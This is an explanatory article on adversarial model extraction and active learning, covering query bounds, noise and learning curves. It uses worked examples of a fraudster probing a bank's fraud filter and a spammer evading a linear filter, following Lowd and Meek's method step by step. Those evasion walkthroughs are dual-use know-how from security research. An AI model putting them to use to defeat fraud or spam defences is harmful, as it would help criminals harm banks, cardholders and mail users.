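# Learning a black-box model by adaptive probing, and why further queries stop helping

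## The hidden model, the probe and the measures of success

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. Most classifiers today are built by machine learning, in which a training procedure adjusts the program's parameters until its outputs match a large set of labelled examples. Organisations often let outsiders use a classifier while keeping the program secret. Some sell its predictions, and others rely on the secrecy for security. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) gives spam filters and fraud detectors as examples of the second kind. But anyone who may use the classifier can send it an input and see the output. With enough outputs, an outsider can train a copy or work out which inputs will get past the original. Researchers in computer security and learning theory have tried to establish how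 many queries that takes, which inputs are worth sending, and why further queries eventually stop helping.

A bank's fraud filter receives a description of each card payment (the amount, the hour, the type of shop, the age of the account) and returns either accept or reject. A fraudster with a card cannot see the filter's parameters or the past payments used to train it, and does not know whether it is a decision tree or a neural network. To the fraudster, the filter is a black box, a model that can be observed only through its answers. A payment sent to see the filter's answer is a probe, or query. The answer is called label-only because it gives the class without a score.

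Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*, study almost exactly this situation. Their attacker knows only which features the classifier uses and the range of values each can take. The attacker sends probes through the same channel as ordinary customers' inputs, which makes the probes hard to tell apart from normal use. The query budget is the number of probes the attacker can send before the defender notices or the money runs out.

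Query budgets vary widely. In the price list that Chandrasekaran and colleagues compiled from commercial prediction services, Amazon charged $0.0001 per online prediction, so a dollar bought ten thousand probes. An attacker probing a bank's fraud filter risks much more with each query. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), a paper on attacking card-fraud detectors, points out that each query is an attempted fraud, and that the attacker may well lose the card if it is refused.

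Every possible payment can be pictured as a point in space, with one axis for each feature. The filter divides this space into a region it accepts and a region it rejects, and the surface between them is the decision boundary. A probe deep inside a region the fraudster already understands returns a predictable answer, so the fraudster mostly needs to learn where the boundary lies. A surrogate is a model the fraudster trains on the answers to stand in for the filter, and model extraction is building a surrogate that reproduces the filter's behaviour. A fraudster who means to keep defrauding the bank for months runs a campaign, which is a long series of attempts that reuses what the fraudster learned from earlier probes.

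The term "black box" covers different levels of access to a model. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, survey 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's predictions. They complain that researchers use the term both for a service that returns only a label and for one that returns the full gradient, meaning how fast the output changes with each input feature. Both services hide the parameters, but the second reveals far more per query. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish five levels of access, from the label alone, through various numbers of confidence scores, to the raw values from which the model computes those scores. The bank's filter is at the low end of this range.

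### Accuracy, fidelity and evasion

People probe a hidden model for different reasons, and much confusion comes from measuring success at one goal and reporting it as success at another. Jagielski and colleagues separate theft, where the attacker wants a working model without paying to develop one, from reconnaissance, where the attacker uses the copy to prepare a later attack.

The hidden filter is f and the surrogate is g. A thief cares about task accuracy, the probability that g(x) equals the true class of x, and would rather have a copy without the filter's mistakes. Fidelity is the probability that g(x) = f(x), so a faithful copy has to reproduce those mistakes too. A fraudster wants fraudulent payments that the filter accepts. The evasion rate is the probability that f(x) is "accept" when x is one of the attack samples. The surrogate g is not part of this definition and matters only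 as a tool for choosing the samples.

The ten payments in this table are invented. Copies A, B and C are three surrogates that a fraudster might obtain, and the fraudster sends the bank only the frauds that their copy accepts.

| Payment | In truth | Hidden filter | Copy A | Copy B | Copy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | genuine | accept | accept | accept | reject |
| 2 | genuine | accept | accept | accept | reject |
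| 3 | genuine | accept | accept | accept | reject |
| 4 | genuine | accept | accept | accept | reject |
| 5 | genuine | accept | accept | accept | reject |
| 6 | genuine | reject | accept | reject | reject |
| 7 | fraud | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| 8 | fraud | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| 9 | fraud | accept | reject | accept | accept |
| 10 | fraud | accept | reject | accept | accept |
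| Accuracy | | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Fidelity | | | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Evasion rate | | | nothing to send | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Copy A detects fraud better than the bank's own filter, but it is useless to a fraudster because it doesn't identify the two frauds that the bank lets through. Copy C is a terrible model by ordinary standards, since its owner found one region of payments that the filter accepts and assumed that it rejects everything else. That is still enough for evasion. Sethi and Kantardzic likewise say that an attacker who only needs to know part of the accepted region doesn't need perfect reverse engineering. High fidelity doesn't guarantee evasion either. If copy B's answers on payments 9 and 10 were changed to "reject", it would still agree with the filter on eight payments out of ten, but it would no longer identify any fraud that the filter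 accepts.

Fidelity also depends on which inputs one tests. A copy that matches the filter on last month's payments may disagree with it on others. The strictest goal, which Jagielski and colleagues call functionally equivalent extraction, requires g(x) = f(x) on every possible input, and they prove that this is infeasible for some networks. They construct small networks whose output is zero everywhere except in a region covering a fraction p⁻ᵏ of the input space, where p is the number of values that a feature can take and k grows with the width of the network. In the worst case the attacker needs on the order of pᵏ queries to find that region. With 8-bit pixels p is 256, so k = 5 means about a trillion queries. Real filters are presumably less extreme, but no practical number of matching answers rules out a small region where the copy is wrong.

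There is no settled standard for how good a surrogate must be. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) write in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* that they know of no work that formally defines a successful extraction. This seems slightly unfair to Chandrasekaran and colleagues, who had proposed a definition five years earlier. Under their definition, an attack with a budget of q queries succeeds if, whichever model from a known family the server holds, the surrogate's error stays below a threshold ε with at least a stated probability. But the definition leaves the error measure to the context, and the table above shows that this choice is decisive.

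### Picking probes from a pool and building them from scratch

A fraudster who can send only two hundred probes should not choose them at random. The problem of choosing them well is older than the attacks and is usually called active learning, in which the learner chooses the examples to be labelled. Settles (2010), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, explains that this is useful because raw data are often plentiful, while labelling takes a person's time. In one of his examples, a program learns to tell newsgroup posts about baseball from posts about hockey. It reaches 73% accuracy with 30 labelled posts chosen at random, and 81% with 30 chosen because its predictions for them were the least certain.

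One can describe such a learner as narrowing the version space, the set of candidate models that fit every answer so far. Probing a payment is useful only if the remaining candidates disagree about it, because then either answer will eliminate some of them.

Two forms of active learning matter for hidden models. In pool-based selection, the learner collects a large set of unlabelled inputs, ranks them by how informative each label is likely to be, and queries the model on the highest-ranked ones. In query synthesis, the learner generates its own inputs and can query any point in the input space, including points that would never occur naturally. Query synthesis has worked poorly with human labellers. Settles describes an experiment by Lang and Baum in which a network learning to read handwriting generated its own queries. Many were hybrid shapes that matched no character, so people could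 not label them meaningfully.

A fraud filter returns accept or reject for any well-formed payment, however odd. This is the main reason an adversary can send any input, while an ordinary learner often cannot. A second reason is that many theoretical results on active learning assume that queries come from the same distribution as the real data, and an attacker doesn't have to respect that assumption. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore treat query synthesis as the natural model of extraction, and they observe that any query-synthesis algorithm that learns a family of models within q queries is already an extraction attack with a budget of q. Card fraud also favours query synthesis. According to *FRAUD-RLA*, realistic payment data are hard for an attacker to obtain, and a random sample would be a poor pool because it would consist almost entirely of genuine payments. Fraudsters can, however,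 set the features of a payment freely, without an existing input to modify.

An attacker who can send any query may still waste many of them on inputs that don't matter for the task. Shafran and colleagues illustrate this with a boundary that is a straight line through the origin, of which only the stretch between x = 20 and x = 80 matters. If the line continues unchanged outside that stretch, two data points anywhere are enough to determine it. But if the boundary follows a different line on each side, an attacker who doesn't know which stretch matters has five parameters to estimate and needs at least six points. Further bends outside the stretch raise the count to ten, though the part that matters hasn't changed. In realistic input spaces, that part is tiny. For models that classify small colour photographs, they estimate that a random input has a 0.00001% probability of resembling real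 data. In their experiments, the real data an attacker already held mattered more than the rule for choosing queries. Those experiments used images and text, so the lesson may be weaker for a filter that reads a handful of payment features, where the input space is far smaller.

### Reading a curve of success against probes

A learning curve is the standard way to show an attack's progress. It plots one measure of success, computed on held-out test inputs, against the number of probes. One method of choosing probes beats another if its curve is higher over most or all of the range. The curve typically rises steeply and then flattens into a plateau, where more probes add little. The number of probes at which the plateau begins is called the knee.

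A single point on the curve can be very misleading. Jagielski and colleagues attacked a classifier of small photographs in two ways. The first trained a surrogate only on the images the attacker had queried. The second also used the many images the attacker held but had not queried, which is called semi-supervised learning.

| Fidelity after | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
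| Queried images only | 53.6% | 74.0% | 87.4% |
| Unqueried images as well | 88.8% | 91.4% | 94.0% |

The second method reached a higher fidelity with 250 queries than the first did with 4,000, sixteen times as many. The last column alone doesn't show this difference, only a lead of under seven points. The first method's curve is still climbing when the second's has nearly levelled off.

Oksuz and colleagues ask for an "anytime fidelity curve", which plots fidelity against the number of queries for the whole run, and a comparison of how many queries each method needs to reach the same fidelity, because a final figure alone can hide whether an explanation saved the attacker ten queries or millions. They also warn that "one query" is not a fixed unit. A service that explains its predictions may evaluate the model many times to answer one request, and a response may be a single label or a long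 list of numbers. Counting is simple for the bank's filter, where each query submits one payment and returns one label. Comparing that count with one from a service that returns gradients would be meaningless.

Curves bend partly because late answers are easier to guess than early ones. In information theory, entropy measures the uncertainty about something that can turn out in several ways. It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all are equally likely. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. An accept-or-reject answer therefore carries at most one bit, and less if the attacker could have guessed it. This idea underlies information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about the hidden model from one more answer.

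So a plateau could mean that the attacker has nearly succeeded. The version space has shrunk to a few nearly identical candidates, further answers are predictable, and the copy is about as good as it needs to be. But curves can also flatten for other reasons. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a classifier of clothing pictures under ideal conditions, with the training data and procedure known, and varied only the random parts of training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Agreement on test pictures stuck at about 93%, and fixing those random parts barely raised it. On images of random pixels, the copies agreed only 59 to 66% of the time. By their account, even an attacker with the owner's exact training set could not exceed that limit by learning from labelled examples. On a curve of test-picture agreement, this would look much like success, so a plateau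 alone doesn't show whether the learner has learned the model or got stuck.

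## One hidden threshold: how much each answer can tell

Suppose the bank's filter accepts a payment if its amount x is below a secret limit w, and rejects it otherwise. Amounts run from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for $1,000. The fraudster doesn't know the limit, so before the first probe every value of w is equally likely. Learning theorists have used this toy problem for decades because almost everything about it can be calculated exactly. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) calls it the high-low game.

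Let L be the largest amount the filter has accepted so far and R the smallest it has rejected, with L = 0 and R = 1 at the start. The limit lies between L and R. This interval, called the version space, has length V = R − L, and every value inside it remains equally likely.

### What one probe gains

To calculate the information gain of a probe, take the entropy of the answer as the fraudster predicts it, and subtract the entropy that the answer would still have, on average, for someone who knew the model:

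gain = H(Y) − E[H(Y | w)]

Here Y is the answer, and E averages over the values of w still in play. Someone who knows the limit can predict every answer of this filter, so the subtracted term is zero until noise comes in. That leaves the fraudster's own uncertainty about the answer. If a fraction p of the interval lies below the probe, the filter rejects the probe with probability p, and

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

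A yes-or-no answer gives an average of 1 bit of information when the probability p of a "yes" is 0.5, 0.47 bits when p is 0.1, and 0.08 bits when p is 0.01. A probe outside the interval that could still contain the threshold gives no information, because the fraudster already knows the answer.

The best probe is therefore the midpoint. The fraudster tries $500, then $250 or $750 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the interval. After n probes V = 2⁻ⁿ, so ten probes leave 1/1,024 of the original $1,000, or just under a dollar. No scheme does better, because finding which of a thousand one-dollar slots holds the limit takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits, and each answer carries at most one.

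If the fraudster picks amounts at random, a probe falls inside the interval with probability V. When it does, p is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the average of H(p) is 1/(2 ln 2) bits, or about 0.72. In nats, the unit of information when logarithms have base e, that average is 1/2, so the expected gain of a random probe is V/2 nats.

The length V after n random probes follows from a symmetry. The limit and the n probes are n + 1 points scattered independently over the range, and they cut it into n + 2 gaps, all with the same expected length of 1/(n + 2). The version space consists of the two gaps on either side of the limit. Its expected length is 2/(n + 2), and so the next random probe gains, on average,

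1/(n + 2) nats = 1/((n + 2) ln 2) bits

| Random probes so far | Expected interval | Gain of the next random probe | Total gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.72 bits | 0 bits |
| 10 | $167 | 0.12 bits | 2.9 bits |
| 100 | $20 | 0.014 bits | 6.1 bits |
| 1,000 | $2 | 0.0014 bits | 9.4 bits |

A halving probe gains one bit, so the last column also gives the equivalent number of halving probes. For a thousand random probes, that number is between nine and ten.

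Random probing slows down while there is still much to learn, because the probes are badly aimed. After a hundred random probes, another random one gains 0.014 bits. The limit could still be anywhere in a range of about $20, and a probe in the middle of that range would gain seventy times as much.

Much of this doesn't show up in fidelity. A candidate limit drawn at random from the interval disagrees with the filter on V/3 of all amounts, on average, so fidelity is about 99% after either five halving probes or a hundred random ones. Both fidelity curves look flat from there on, even though every further halving probe still gains a full bit. Those bits determine the limit to the dollar and then to the cent, a refinement that a test on a few hundred payments would hardly detect.

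### A narrow band, and the need for a seed

Halving worked because the fraudster knew in advance that the filter accepts $0 and refuses $1,000. Suppose instead that the filter accepts only amounts within a $10 band, perhaps because the card exists to pay for one subscription, and that the fraudster doesn't know where the band is. A random probe has about a 1% chance of landing in it. A refusal gives about 0.014 bits of information and an acceptance 6.6, so the average gain is about 0.08 bits. Random probes take 100 attempts on average to produce the first acceptance. Stepping through the range $10 at a time takes about 50 on average and 100 at worst, but it still means checking the possibilities one by one.

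After the first hit, the fraudster has an accepted amount with refused amounts on both sides, and runs a binary search for each end of the band. Each search takes at most ten probes to locate the end to within a dollar, and fewer if earlier refusals were close to it.

Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005) turned this into a lower bound that holds for any choice of probes. The range is divided into 1/ε bands, each holding a fraction ε of the inputs. One candidate accepts nothing, and each of the others accepts exactly one band. The bands don't overlap, so a refusal eliminates only one candidate. A learner that must get its error below ε whichever candidate is correct therefore needs on the order of 1/ε labels, the same as with random examples. For a band that holds a fraction i of the inputs, finding it takes about 1/i labels and measuring it takes about log(1/ε).

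If somebody supplies one accepted example, the number of queries needed to learn an interval falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε) (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016, *Search Improves Label for Active Learning*). The paper describes a person building a hate-speech filter, who finds the first positive examples with a web search because random posts might contain none. A fraudster can find an accepted example more easily, since any ordinary purchase that the bank accepted will do. With one example from each class, halving also works for any number of features. The fraudster draws a straight line from an accepted payment to a refused one and halves along it to find a point on the boundary.

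However, a seed only helps with its own region. If the filter accepts several separate bands, two halving searches around one seed will measure that band but won't show whether others exist. In the algorithm of Beygelzimer and colleagues, the learner assumes as few bands as its examples allow and adds one only when a search finds an example that every remaining candidate gets wrong. An attacker can't use this method because they have nobody to run the search.

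Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman object that people read too much into lower bounds of order 1/ε. They show that active learning helps in the limit, often exponentially, in many problems where researchers had thought it useless. The two results are compatible because Dasgupta fixes the precision and then picks the worst band for it, while Balcan and colleagues fix the band and let the precision grow. In their setting, the hundred blind probes are needed only once, however precise the answer must be. But an attacker limited to fifty probes can use them all before the blind search ends, so Dasgupta's bound is the relevant one.

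How much the bound limits an attacker also depends on where the attacker may probe. Dasgupta gives a version with two features, in which all real inputs lie on a circle and the boundary can be any straight line. If the line cuts off a fraction ε of the inputs, a learner restricted to points on the circle again needs about 1/ε labels. On a concentric circle a thousand times larger, the same line passes very close to the centre relative to the circle's size and splits the points almost evenly, so two opposite points will nearly always get different answers. An attacker who can construct any input can therefore start a binary search between them at once. Dasgupta's own variant instead adds to the data a tiny fraction of inputs that the difficult boundaries divide in half. This reduces the label count to the order of log(1/ε), provided the learner gathers enough unlabelled inputs to find the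 useful ones. An attacker who constructs inputs doesn't need to gather them, although the distant points may be unavailable if fields have a limited range, such as the hour of a payment. No similar method speeds up the search for a narrow band.

### Boundaries in many dimensions

A real filter uses many features. The simplest boundary is then a hyperplane, the flat surface that generalises a point on a line and a line in a plane. The filter multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and accepts or rejects the input according to the sign of the total.

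Theorists compare families of such models by their VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For a single threshold it is 1, because the threshold can be on either side of one point, but the filter can't refuse the smaller of two amounts and accept the larger. For intervals it is 2, and for hyperplanes through the origin it equals the number of features.

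The VC dimension d limits how much random probes can reveal. A family of dimension d can label m points in at most (em/d)ᵈ different ways, so the answers to m random probes carry at most d log₂(em/d) bits in total, as Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997) note in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*. With twenty features (d = 20) and a thousand random probes, the limit is 142 bits, compared with the thousand bits that a thousand yes-or-no answers could carry. A total that grows like d ln m gains about d/m nats from the m-th probe. The 1/n decline derived above for one threshold is therefore the general pattern for noiseless random probing, multiplied by the dimension.

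Halving should avoid the decline, but in many dimensions the version space is an irregular body with very many faces, and finding a probe that cuts its volume in half is impractical. Seung and colleagues proposed query by committee as a workaround. The learner draws a committee of a few random candidates from the version space and looks for an input on which they split evenly. Two candidates are enough for this to work. The learner takes a random input, computes each candidate's label for it, and queries the hidden model only if the two labels differ. If an input divides the version space into fractions F and 1 − F, the labels differ with probability 2F(1 − F), which is highest for an even split.

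For a single threshold, a random probe from inside the interval where the threshold could still lie gains 0.72 bits, and a probe at the midpoint gains 1. *Information, prediction, and query by committee*, by Freund, Seung and colleagues, gives 0.84 bits for a probe chosen by a committee of two. Collecting ten bits therefore takes about fourteen random probes, twelve committee probes or ten midpoint probes. Most of the advantage over blind probing comes from skipping probes outside the interval, whose answers are already known, and rather little comes from choosing carefully among the rest.

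The choice of query matters more in higher dimensions. Freund and colleagues study a class of boundaries for which random queries gain almost no information as the dimension grows, because each query typically leaves nearly all of the version space's volume on one side of the cut. They prove that a committee of two still gains at least 0.672 bits per query in any dimension, as long as the version space is convex.

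They also prove that a guaranteed gain of this kind makes the error fall exponentially with the number of queries. If each query gains at least g bits, n queries gain at least about gn bits. The learner picks those queries from a stream of random inputs, and the first m inputs contain only about d log₂ m bits in total. The queries can't gain more than that, so m must grow exponentially with n, and the learner must skip exponentially longer stretches of the stream between queries. It skips an input when two random candidates from the version space agree on it, so long stretches mean that disagreement has become rare. To the learner, the hidden model is one more random draw from the version space, so a random candidate disagrees with it exactly as often as two random candidates disagree with each other. The proof assumes noiseless answers and a hidden model that belongs to the learner's family.

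The same paper contains a warning against choosing queries only for the number of bits they yield. Suppose the bank has two limits, one for online payments and one for shops, and half of all payments are of each type. The version space is a rectangle whose sides, a and b, are the ranges of values still possible for the online and shop limits. A fraudster who keeps halving a and never probes the shop limit gains one bit per probe, which is the maximum. But the average error is (a + b)/6, and b stays at 1. As a shrinks toward zero, the error therefore approaches one sixth and fidelity levels off at 83%. Freund and colleagues avoid this by drawing candidate queries from the stream of real inputs, which an attacker without real data cannot do.

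The number of labels needed by a learner that queries whenever any two remaining candidates disagree also depends on the disagreement coefficient θ. For each r, the disagreement region is the set of inputs on which at least two candidates disagree, counting only candidates that differ from the truth on at most a fraction r of inputs. θ is the largest ratio of that region's share of the inputs to r. For a threshold, candidates within r of the truth lie up to r to either side, so the region has size 2r and θ = 2. Dasgupta reports in *Two faces of active learning* that, with noiseless answers, such a learner needs about θd log(1/ε) labels, while a learner with random examples needs d/ε. For hyperplanes through the origin, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere, θ grows no faster than √d. For a band that holds a fraction i of the inputs, θ is at least 1/i, which is 100 for the subscription card.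 Once the learner has narrowed its search to that band, it behaves as if θ were 4.

The logarithmic label count may apply only once the error is already fairly low. In a test with ten features, where the best hyperplane gets 5% of inputs wrong, Dasgupta found that active learning had no advantage over random examples until the error fell to about 8%. After that, the active learner needed fifty labels to reach an error that would take about five hundred random examples. The learner discarded candidates using an idealised rule that nobody could apply in practice, so real gains would presumably be smaller.

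Unlike these learners, the method in *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (Chen, Hassani and Karbasi, 2016) builds its own probes. It learns hyperplanes through the origin by reducing the problem to halving on a circle. The unknown is h, the direction perpendicular to the boundary in d dimensions.

1. Take two of the d axes and consider only probes in the plane they span. The answers there depend only on the shadow that h casts on that plane, which is an angle.
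2. Find the angle by halving. The first answer restricts it to half the circle, the next to a quarter, and log₂(π/ε) answers pin the direction down to within ε.
3. Replace the two axes by the direction just found. One fewer axis remains.
4. Repeat until a single direction is left, after d − 1 rounds. This is the estimate of h.

Errors build up over the rounds, to at most 5ε(d − 1), so each round has to be more precise than the final answer. For 25 features and a final error of 0.01, each round needs 16 probes, so the 24 rounds take 384. For 50 features the total is 833. Halving the final error adds only one probe to each round. The total is on the order of d log(1/ε), and Chen and colleagues cite a counting argument that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The number of directions distinguishable at precision ε grows roughly like (1/ε) to a power close to d, and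 each answer at best halves the number of remaining candidates.

This is the theory's most favourable result for an attacker, and it depends on the boundary being flat and the attacker being allowed to probe in any direction. A filter with a curved boundary requires a richer family of models, with more parameters to estimate.

### Answers with errors in them

Suppose the bank flips each answer independently with probability 0.1. The subtracted term in the information gain is then no longer zero. At the midpoint both answers are equally likely, so H(Y) is still 1 bit, but even someone who knew the limit would be unsure whether the answer had been flipped, and that uncertainty is H(0.1) = 0.47 bits. The probe therefore gains 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, and collecting ten bits takes at least nineteen probes on average instead of ten.

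Plain halving performs far worse than that. It discards half the interval after every answer, so a single false answer discards the half that contains the limit. The chance of ten true answers in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis* (Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang, 2015) presents a method for hyperplanes that shrinks an approximate version space in the same irreversible way, and Chen and colleagues found that it breaks down under even small amounts of noise.

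The remedy is to shift belief between possible limits without ruling any out. Suppose the filter accepts the first probe, at $500. Limits above $500 become 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 times as likely, and limits below it become 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 times as likely. The next probe goes to the point with half of the belief on each side, which is now $722 instead of $750. If the first answer was false, later answers will gradually shift belief back below $500. The average gain per answer is 0.9 log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2, which is again 0.53 bits.

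Chen and colleagues prove that repeating every probe and taking the majority answer is wasteful in general. Seven repetitions of each of ten halving steps succeed about 97% of the time but take seventy probes. Their method for hyperplanes uses the belief-shifting rule instead, and the total number of probes still grows only with the logarithm of the precision. With 10% of answers flipped, and budgets of 800 probes for 25 features and 1,800 for 50, their estimates were around a hundred times more precise than those of the standard active-learning rules. Yan and Zhang (2017), in *Revisiting Perceptron*, reach a similar conclusion for a learner that picks from real inputs. Flips at a rate of up to η multiply the number of labels needed by 1/(1 − 2η)², which is about 1.6 at a rate of 0.1 and 25 at a rate of 0.4, but that number still grows only with the logarithm of the precision.

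So a sharp threshold takes more probes to find when answers are randomly flipped, but the shape of the curve stays the same. A gradual threshold changes the shape. Suppose the chance of rejection rises smoothly with the amount, from near zero well below w to near one well above it, following an S-shaped (logistic) function with a scale of $50. Answers are then nearly random close to w and predictable far from it. Even if the fraudster places every probe exactly at w, where it is most useful, the standard deviation of the estimate after n answers is about $100/√n. Precision to a dollar therefore takes about 10,000 probes, compared with ten for the sharp threshold.

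The general rule covers any model with d parameters whose answer probabilities change smoothly with those parameters. Assume a fixed design, meaning that the attacker settles the mix of probes in advance. After many answers, the attacker's belief about the parameters approaches a bell curve in d dimensions, with a width proportional to 1/√n in each. The volume it covers shrinks like n to the power −d/2. Entropy is the logarithm of that volume, up to a constant, so the total information grows like (d/2) ln n, and the n-th answer adds

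(d/2) ln(n/(n − 1)) ≈ d/(2n) nats

With twenty parameters (d = 20), the thousandth answer (n = 1000) adds 0.01 nats, or 0.014 bits. Adapting the probes raises the total information by a constant amount, but the gain per answer still falls as d/(2n) as long as there is a limit to how sharply any one answer depends on the parameters.

Both kinds of noise so far are drawn again at every probe. A bank could instead decide once, for each possible payment, whether to flip the answer, and keep to that decision. The fraudster then learns nothing by repeating a probe, because the answer is always the same. If the flips are scattered at random, the fraudster can still average over neighbouring amounts and locate the limit as accurately as before. But even a copy with exactly the right limit agrees with the filter on only 90% of new payments, because the flipped 10% follow no pattern the copy could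 learn. More probes cannot raise fidelity above that level. Defenders who randomise or withhold answers rely partly on such ceilings.

Fixed errors can also come in blocks, and then averaging over neighbours fails too, because the neighbours are wrong together. The fraudster faces the same problem whether the bank planted such a block or the filter isn't of the assumed type. Dasgupta shows how a block can trap a learner. Nine tenths of the inputs lie in two large groups at the ends of the range, with two small groups of 5% each between them, and no threshold quite fits the true labels. Suppose a learner starts with a few random examples and then always probes closest to its current threshold. It will probably see only the large groups at first and place its first threshold inside one of the small groups. It then never visits the other small group and mislabels all of it. Its error converges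 to 5%, while the best threshold achieves 2.5%, and further probes don't change this. A learner that tracks every plausible threshold does probe the neglected group, because those thresholds still label it differently.

Even a careful learner needs more than a logarithmic number of labels when no candidate fits exactly. The same survey by Dasgupta quotes a bound for the case where the best candidate in the family has error ν. In some cases, any active learner needs on the order of dν²/ε² labels to come within ε of that candidate. This number is small while ε is larger than ν, but once ε is well below ν, each halving of ε requires four times as many labels. The learning curve therefore starts out steep and flattens at about the point where the remaining error is comparable with ν.

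### Whether a 1/n curve has a knee

The expected error of random probing on the sharp threshold is 2/(3(n + 2)) after n probes. Plotted against n, it drops steeply and then becomes almost flat, and most people would readily point to a knee. A common way to locate the knee is to draw a straight line from the first point of the plot to the last and find where the curve lies farthest below it. For a plot that ends at N probes, this is at n = √(2(N + 2)) − 2.

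| Plot ends at | Apparent knee |
|---|---|
| 100 probes | 12 |
| 1,000 probes | 43 |
| 10,000 probes | 139 |

The knee moves because the curve has no scale of its own. Doubling n + 2 halves the error whether n is ten or ten million, so the curve is nearly a straight line on log-log axes. The d/(2n) decline behaves the same way. The halving curve does have a scale, because each probe cuts the error in half, and the same construction moves its knee only from 6 to 13 when the plot grows from 100 probes to 10,000. A knee in an experimental curve therefore means little until someone extends the run and checks that the knee stays where it was.

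A real knee requires a second quantity to compare the error with, such as an error floor or the price of a probe. If 1% of the filter's answers are unlearnable, the error after n probes is roughly 0.01 + 2/(3(n + 2)), and the part that probing can remove equals the part that it can't at about 65 probes. More probes clearly help well before that point and hardly matter well after it, and extending the plot doesn't move the point. Suppose instead that each percentage point of error costs the fraudster $60 and each probe costs 10 cents. The next probe is then worth its price until about the 198th. If the bank makes probes four times as expensive, the fraudster should stop at about 98.

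## Spam filters: evading a classifier without learning all of it

A filter blocks a spammer's message that sells well. Some altered version would get through, and the spammer wants the one that keeps the most of the sales pitch. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many probes it takes to find that version, and named the problem adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE). The name is slightly misleading, because the spammer only has to find one message and doesn't need to reconstruct the filter.

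The spammer starts with one blocked message and one accepted message, and can probe any input. A cost function a(x) gives the loss from sending x instead of the ideal message xᵃ. Lowd and Meek mostly use a linear cost:

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

Here aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. Deleting the product's name, for example, would cost more than deleting most other words. The minimal adversarial cost, or MAC, is the lowest cost of any message that the filter accepts. The spammer succeeds by finding an accepted message whose cost is at most k times the MAC. A family of filters is "ACRE k-learnable" if some method always finds such a message with a polynomial number of probes. The polynomial is in the number of features and the length of a full description of the filter and the two starting messages.

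Under this definition, the spammer gains nothing by matching the filter's decisions on typical mail. The evasion rate isn't informative either, because the spammer has an accepted message before the first probe and could send it every time, although it wouldn't sell anything. The probes lower the cost, so the natural learning curve for this attack plots the lowest cost of any accepted message found so far against the number of probes.

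Against some filters, no such search is practical. Suppose a filter looks at n words, each present or absent, and accepts exactly two of the 2ⁿ possible messages. If the spammer knows the less useful one, only a lucky guess or an exponentially long search will find the more useful one. This is the same difficulty as the narrow band in the threshold problem, except that here one accepted example doesn't help.

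### Two features and a straight boundary

Linear filters are much easier to evade. Suppose a filter doubles the percentage of capital letters in a message, adds the percentage of the text that consists of links, and blocks the message if the total exceeds 70. The spammer knows the two features but not the weights or the threshold. The spammer's ideal message has 30% capitals and 50% links, so it scores 110 and the filter blocks it. A newsletter with 5% capitals and 10% links scores 20 and gets through. Lowd and Meek's method then works as follows.

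1. Give the spam the newsletter's values, one feature at a time, until the answer changes. With capitals cut to 5% the score is 60 and the filter accepts. The last two messages differ only in capitals, so capitals must count against a message.
2. Halve the interval between those two messages. With links at 50%, the answer changes at 10% capitals.
3. Step one percentage point to the accepted side, to 9% capitals. The message now has exactly as much room to spare as one point of capitals is worth.
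4. Raise the links, in doubling steps and then by halving, until the filter blocks the message again. This happens at 52%. Two points of links use up the room that one point of capitals left, so capitals weigh twice as much as links.

Only the ratio matters, because multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same number doesn't move the boundary. Each additional feature takes one more search like the one in step 4.

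The ideal spam is 40 above the threshold. To remove the excess, the spammer can cut capitals by 20 points or links by 40. If every point costs the same, cutting capitals costs less. If a point of capitals costs three times as much as a point of links, the costs are 60 and 40, so cutting links costs less. A mixture never costs less than the better of the two. In general, the spammer should change only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost per point, and Lowd and Meek prove that this achieves a cost within any chosen factor 1 + ε of the MAC.

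So far the spammer has effectively copied the filter, because the relative weights and one point on the boundary determine a linear filter. Lowd and Meek's results for word features depend much less on learning the filter.

### Half a million Hotmail messages

A message either contains a word or doesn't, so there is no range of values to halve. Even finding out which words matter can be intractable. Suppose one word has a weight of 0.5, while the threshold and all the other weights are whole numbers. That word can push a message over the threshold only if the weights of some combination of the other words add up to exactly the threshold. Finding such a combination is the subset-sum problem, for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as the list of numbers grows.

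If every changed word costs the same, the spammer can still guarantee a cost of at most twice the MAC. The search starts from the accepted message and lists the words in which it differs from the ideal spam. The spammer undoes any single change, or replaces any two changes with one new change, if the filter still accepts the result. When neither step works, no accepted message can have fewer than half as many changes. If one did, its most useful change would outweigh the two least useful changes in the current message, and replacing those two with it would have succeeded.

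The search can stop before it reaches the optimum. Suppose the spam is 10 points over the threshold, and the current message gets under it with three changes worth 4, 3 and 3 points. Two other changes, worth 5 points each, would also work. But replacing any two of the three changes with one worth 5 brings the total to at most 9 points, so the search ends with three changes even though two would be enough.

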